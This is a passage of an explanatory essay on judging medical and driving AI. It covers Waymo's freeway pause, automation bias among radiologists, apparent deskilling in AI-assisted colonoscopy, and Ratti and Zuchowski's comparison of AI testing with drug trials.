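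This is a strong kind of evidence. Crashes are hard to miss, and misreading a few signs doesn't affect the comparison if nobody gets hurt. But the comparison is still an average over the roads and situations the cars have met. The same article reports that on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, while its cars kept driving in cities.

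Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers overall and still handle one unusual situation badly. The construction closure would not have appeared in the injury figures because nobody was hurt. Waymo could respond by withdrawing its cars from freeways, but a clinic can restrict its X-ray software in the same way only if it knows which types of images the software reads badly.

### Whether a human reader is an independent check

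Institutions usually answer these worries by asking a person to review the output. NHS England tells clinicians they must check an AI scribe's notes before adding them to a patient's record. The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI in medical devices from August 2028. A reviewer is an independent check only if she is about as likely to be right when the program is wrong as when it is right.

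In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image, which they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, but the experimenters had made them wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
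|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Psychologists call this tendency to go along with a machine "automation bias". Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time. The experiment was small, and a rating one step off counted as wrong even where the difference might not have mattered to the patient. Wrong suggestions were also far more common than they should be in a good product, which may have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work, where long runs of correct outputs encourage people to relax.

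*Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* cites a study by Bernstein and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung cancer raised more false alarms when the AI's result was wrong.

Automation bias may hardly show in a hospital's overall figures. Suppose the program is right for 95% of images and the very experienced radiologists behave as they did in the experiment. They will be right about 80% of the time overall, only two points below their best. But they will miss more than half of the program's errors, which matters if the hospital is counting on them to catch those errors.

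People can also trust a learned sensor too little. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave 180 radiologists chest X-rays to read, with and without predictions from a network trained on the CheXpert images. The network was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. They gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the network's predictions and their own judgments as independent, although both were based on the same image, so they became too confident when the two agreed.

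Even so, MASAI is good evidence that a person and a program can work well together. Radiologists with AI support found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. But the result doesn't show how often the radiologists corrected the program, and a combination can do well mainly because the program does.

A hospital can make the reviewer more independent by having her record her own reading before she sees the output. This takes longer, so few hospitals that bought the software to save time will want to do it. A doctor who reads a scribe's note the same afternoon can compare it with her own memory of the consultation, but by the end of a long clinic she may remember the visit largely as the note describes it. The nurse who can't read X-rays has even less to go on. Asking her to approve each score would put her name on the result without adding a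 check.

### Whether people lose the skill to check

Reviewers also need to stay good at the task. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the live video. Doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it, so the team compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after.

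The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the team adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The natural explanation is that the doctors had got used to waiting for the program to point things out, but the study was not randomised and had no comparison group of doctors who had never used AI. The patients who had unaided colonoscopies after AI was introduced may have differed from those before, or the doctors may have been busier. Even with the AI, the same centres found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it arrived. Since AI has usually raised detection in randomised trials, something besides the doctors' skill had probably changed.

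Three months would be a short time for experts to lose a skill, but it may be long enough to change where they look. The study is a good reason to measure how well experts perform unaided wherever such programs are in daily use. It's too early to say how large the effect is or whether practice would reverse it. If the effect is real, it matters most when the software breaks down, or when a system like Vara's detects a problem and hands a site's mammograms back to radiologists who have been reading fewer normal ones.

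### Whether trials can stand in for understanding

MASAI worked even though no one could explain the program's scores. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London argued that doctors have always used treatments they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, relying on evidence that it worked. London thinks people can also rely on opaque programs if careful tests show that the programs work.

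*Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, by Ratti and Zuchowski, examines whether the success of randomised trials for drugs is a reason to expect them to work for AI. According to London, knowledge about drugs and learned models has the same three weaknesses: it consists mainly of associations, it owes little to theory, and the mechanism is often opaque. Randomised trials overcome these weaknesses for drugs. Ratti and Zuchowski argue that nothing about the weaknesses guarantees this, and that medicine learned from experience that trials work for drugs despite them.

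They think the comparison is more useful as a source of methods. They follow the example of the physicist George Gamow, who in the 1950s treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem. This gave biologists a way to start, though it didn't prove anything about DNA.

Ratti and Zuchowski borrow from medicine the idea that drug research produces information as well as a drug. A pill is useful only together with knowledge of the dose, the timing, the patients it suits and the results to expect. Kimmelman and London call this package an intervention ensemble. Researchers vary its parts until they find the combination with the best balance of benefit and risk, and the limits beyond which the drug stops being useful.

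Ratti and Zuchowski propose a similar package for a learned model, which they call a learning ensemble. It has three parts:

- The boundaries cover the conditions in which the system works, including its users, its equipment and the data it learned from.
- The performance part gives its success rates and explains the choice of measure, for instance how the developers balanced missed cases against false alarms.
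- The functional part describes what the output is for, and gives evidence that it serves that purpose.

A well-made package can support the conclusion that a system is reliable in the conditions where its makers tested it. It can also support the conclusion that the system will be reliable somewhere else, because a user can compare her own conditions with the ones described. Ratti and Zuchowski add that a system built to inform a doctor's decision can't be assumed reliable when it makes the decision itself. By that standard, PRAIM supports using Vara's program alongside radiologists, but the company needs other evidence to support using it alone. The Dutch eye-screening result shows why the performance part must include the grading standard as well as the percentage.

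History offers a good argument for testing software together with the radiologists who use it. From the late 1990s, American clinics adopted an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, after studies suggested it would help radiologists find more cancers. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared readings of more than 600,000 mammograms with and without the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without, and specificity was almost the same. By then, most clinics had been using the software for years. A large randomised trial at the start could have shown much sooner whether the software helped.

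The comparison with drugs is weakest where a user has to decide whether her conditions are similar enough to those in which the tool was tested. Even if nobody knows exactly how a drug works, a doctor who knows that the kidneys remove it from the body knows to be careful with a patient whose kidneys are failing. A hospital with a new X-ray machine may not know whether the change affects its classifier. Ratti and Zuchowski accept that people can foresee some failures only if they know which features a model uses. Their example is a program that diagnoses Covid from symptoms. The symptoms change as the virus changes, but a doctor can anticipate the problem only if she knows that the program relies on them. Testing the model at each new site can partly make up for this missing knowledge.

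Software also changes faster than drugs do. A drug's molecule stays the same, so a trial from 20 years ago still applies to it. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its final results in January 2026, and a developer can release several new versions in that time. If each version needed its own trial of 100,000 women, the next version would arrive before the trial finished. Regulators could accept a smaller test for a small update, as they accept smaller studies for generic drugs, but the developer would have to show that the update is small. A generic manufacturer can show by chemistry that its molecule is the same as the original. Two versions of a network can have the same average score and fail on different patients, so showing that an update is small would take some knowledge of what had changed inside the network.

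A trial measures only the effects its designers thought of. Trials of AI in colonoscopy counted the adenomas that doctors found while the program was running. If using the program makes doctors worse at finding adenomas without it, that side effect appears only when the program is off. Some medicines similarly cause problems when patients stop taking them, so drug researchers follow patients after the last dose. Hospitals could do the same by regularly measuring how well their doctors work without the program.
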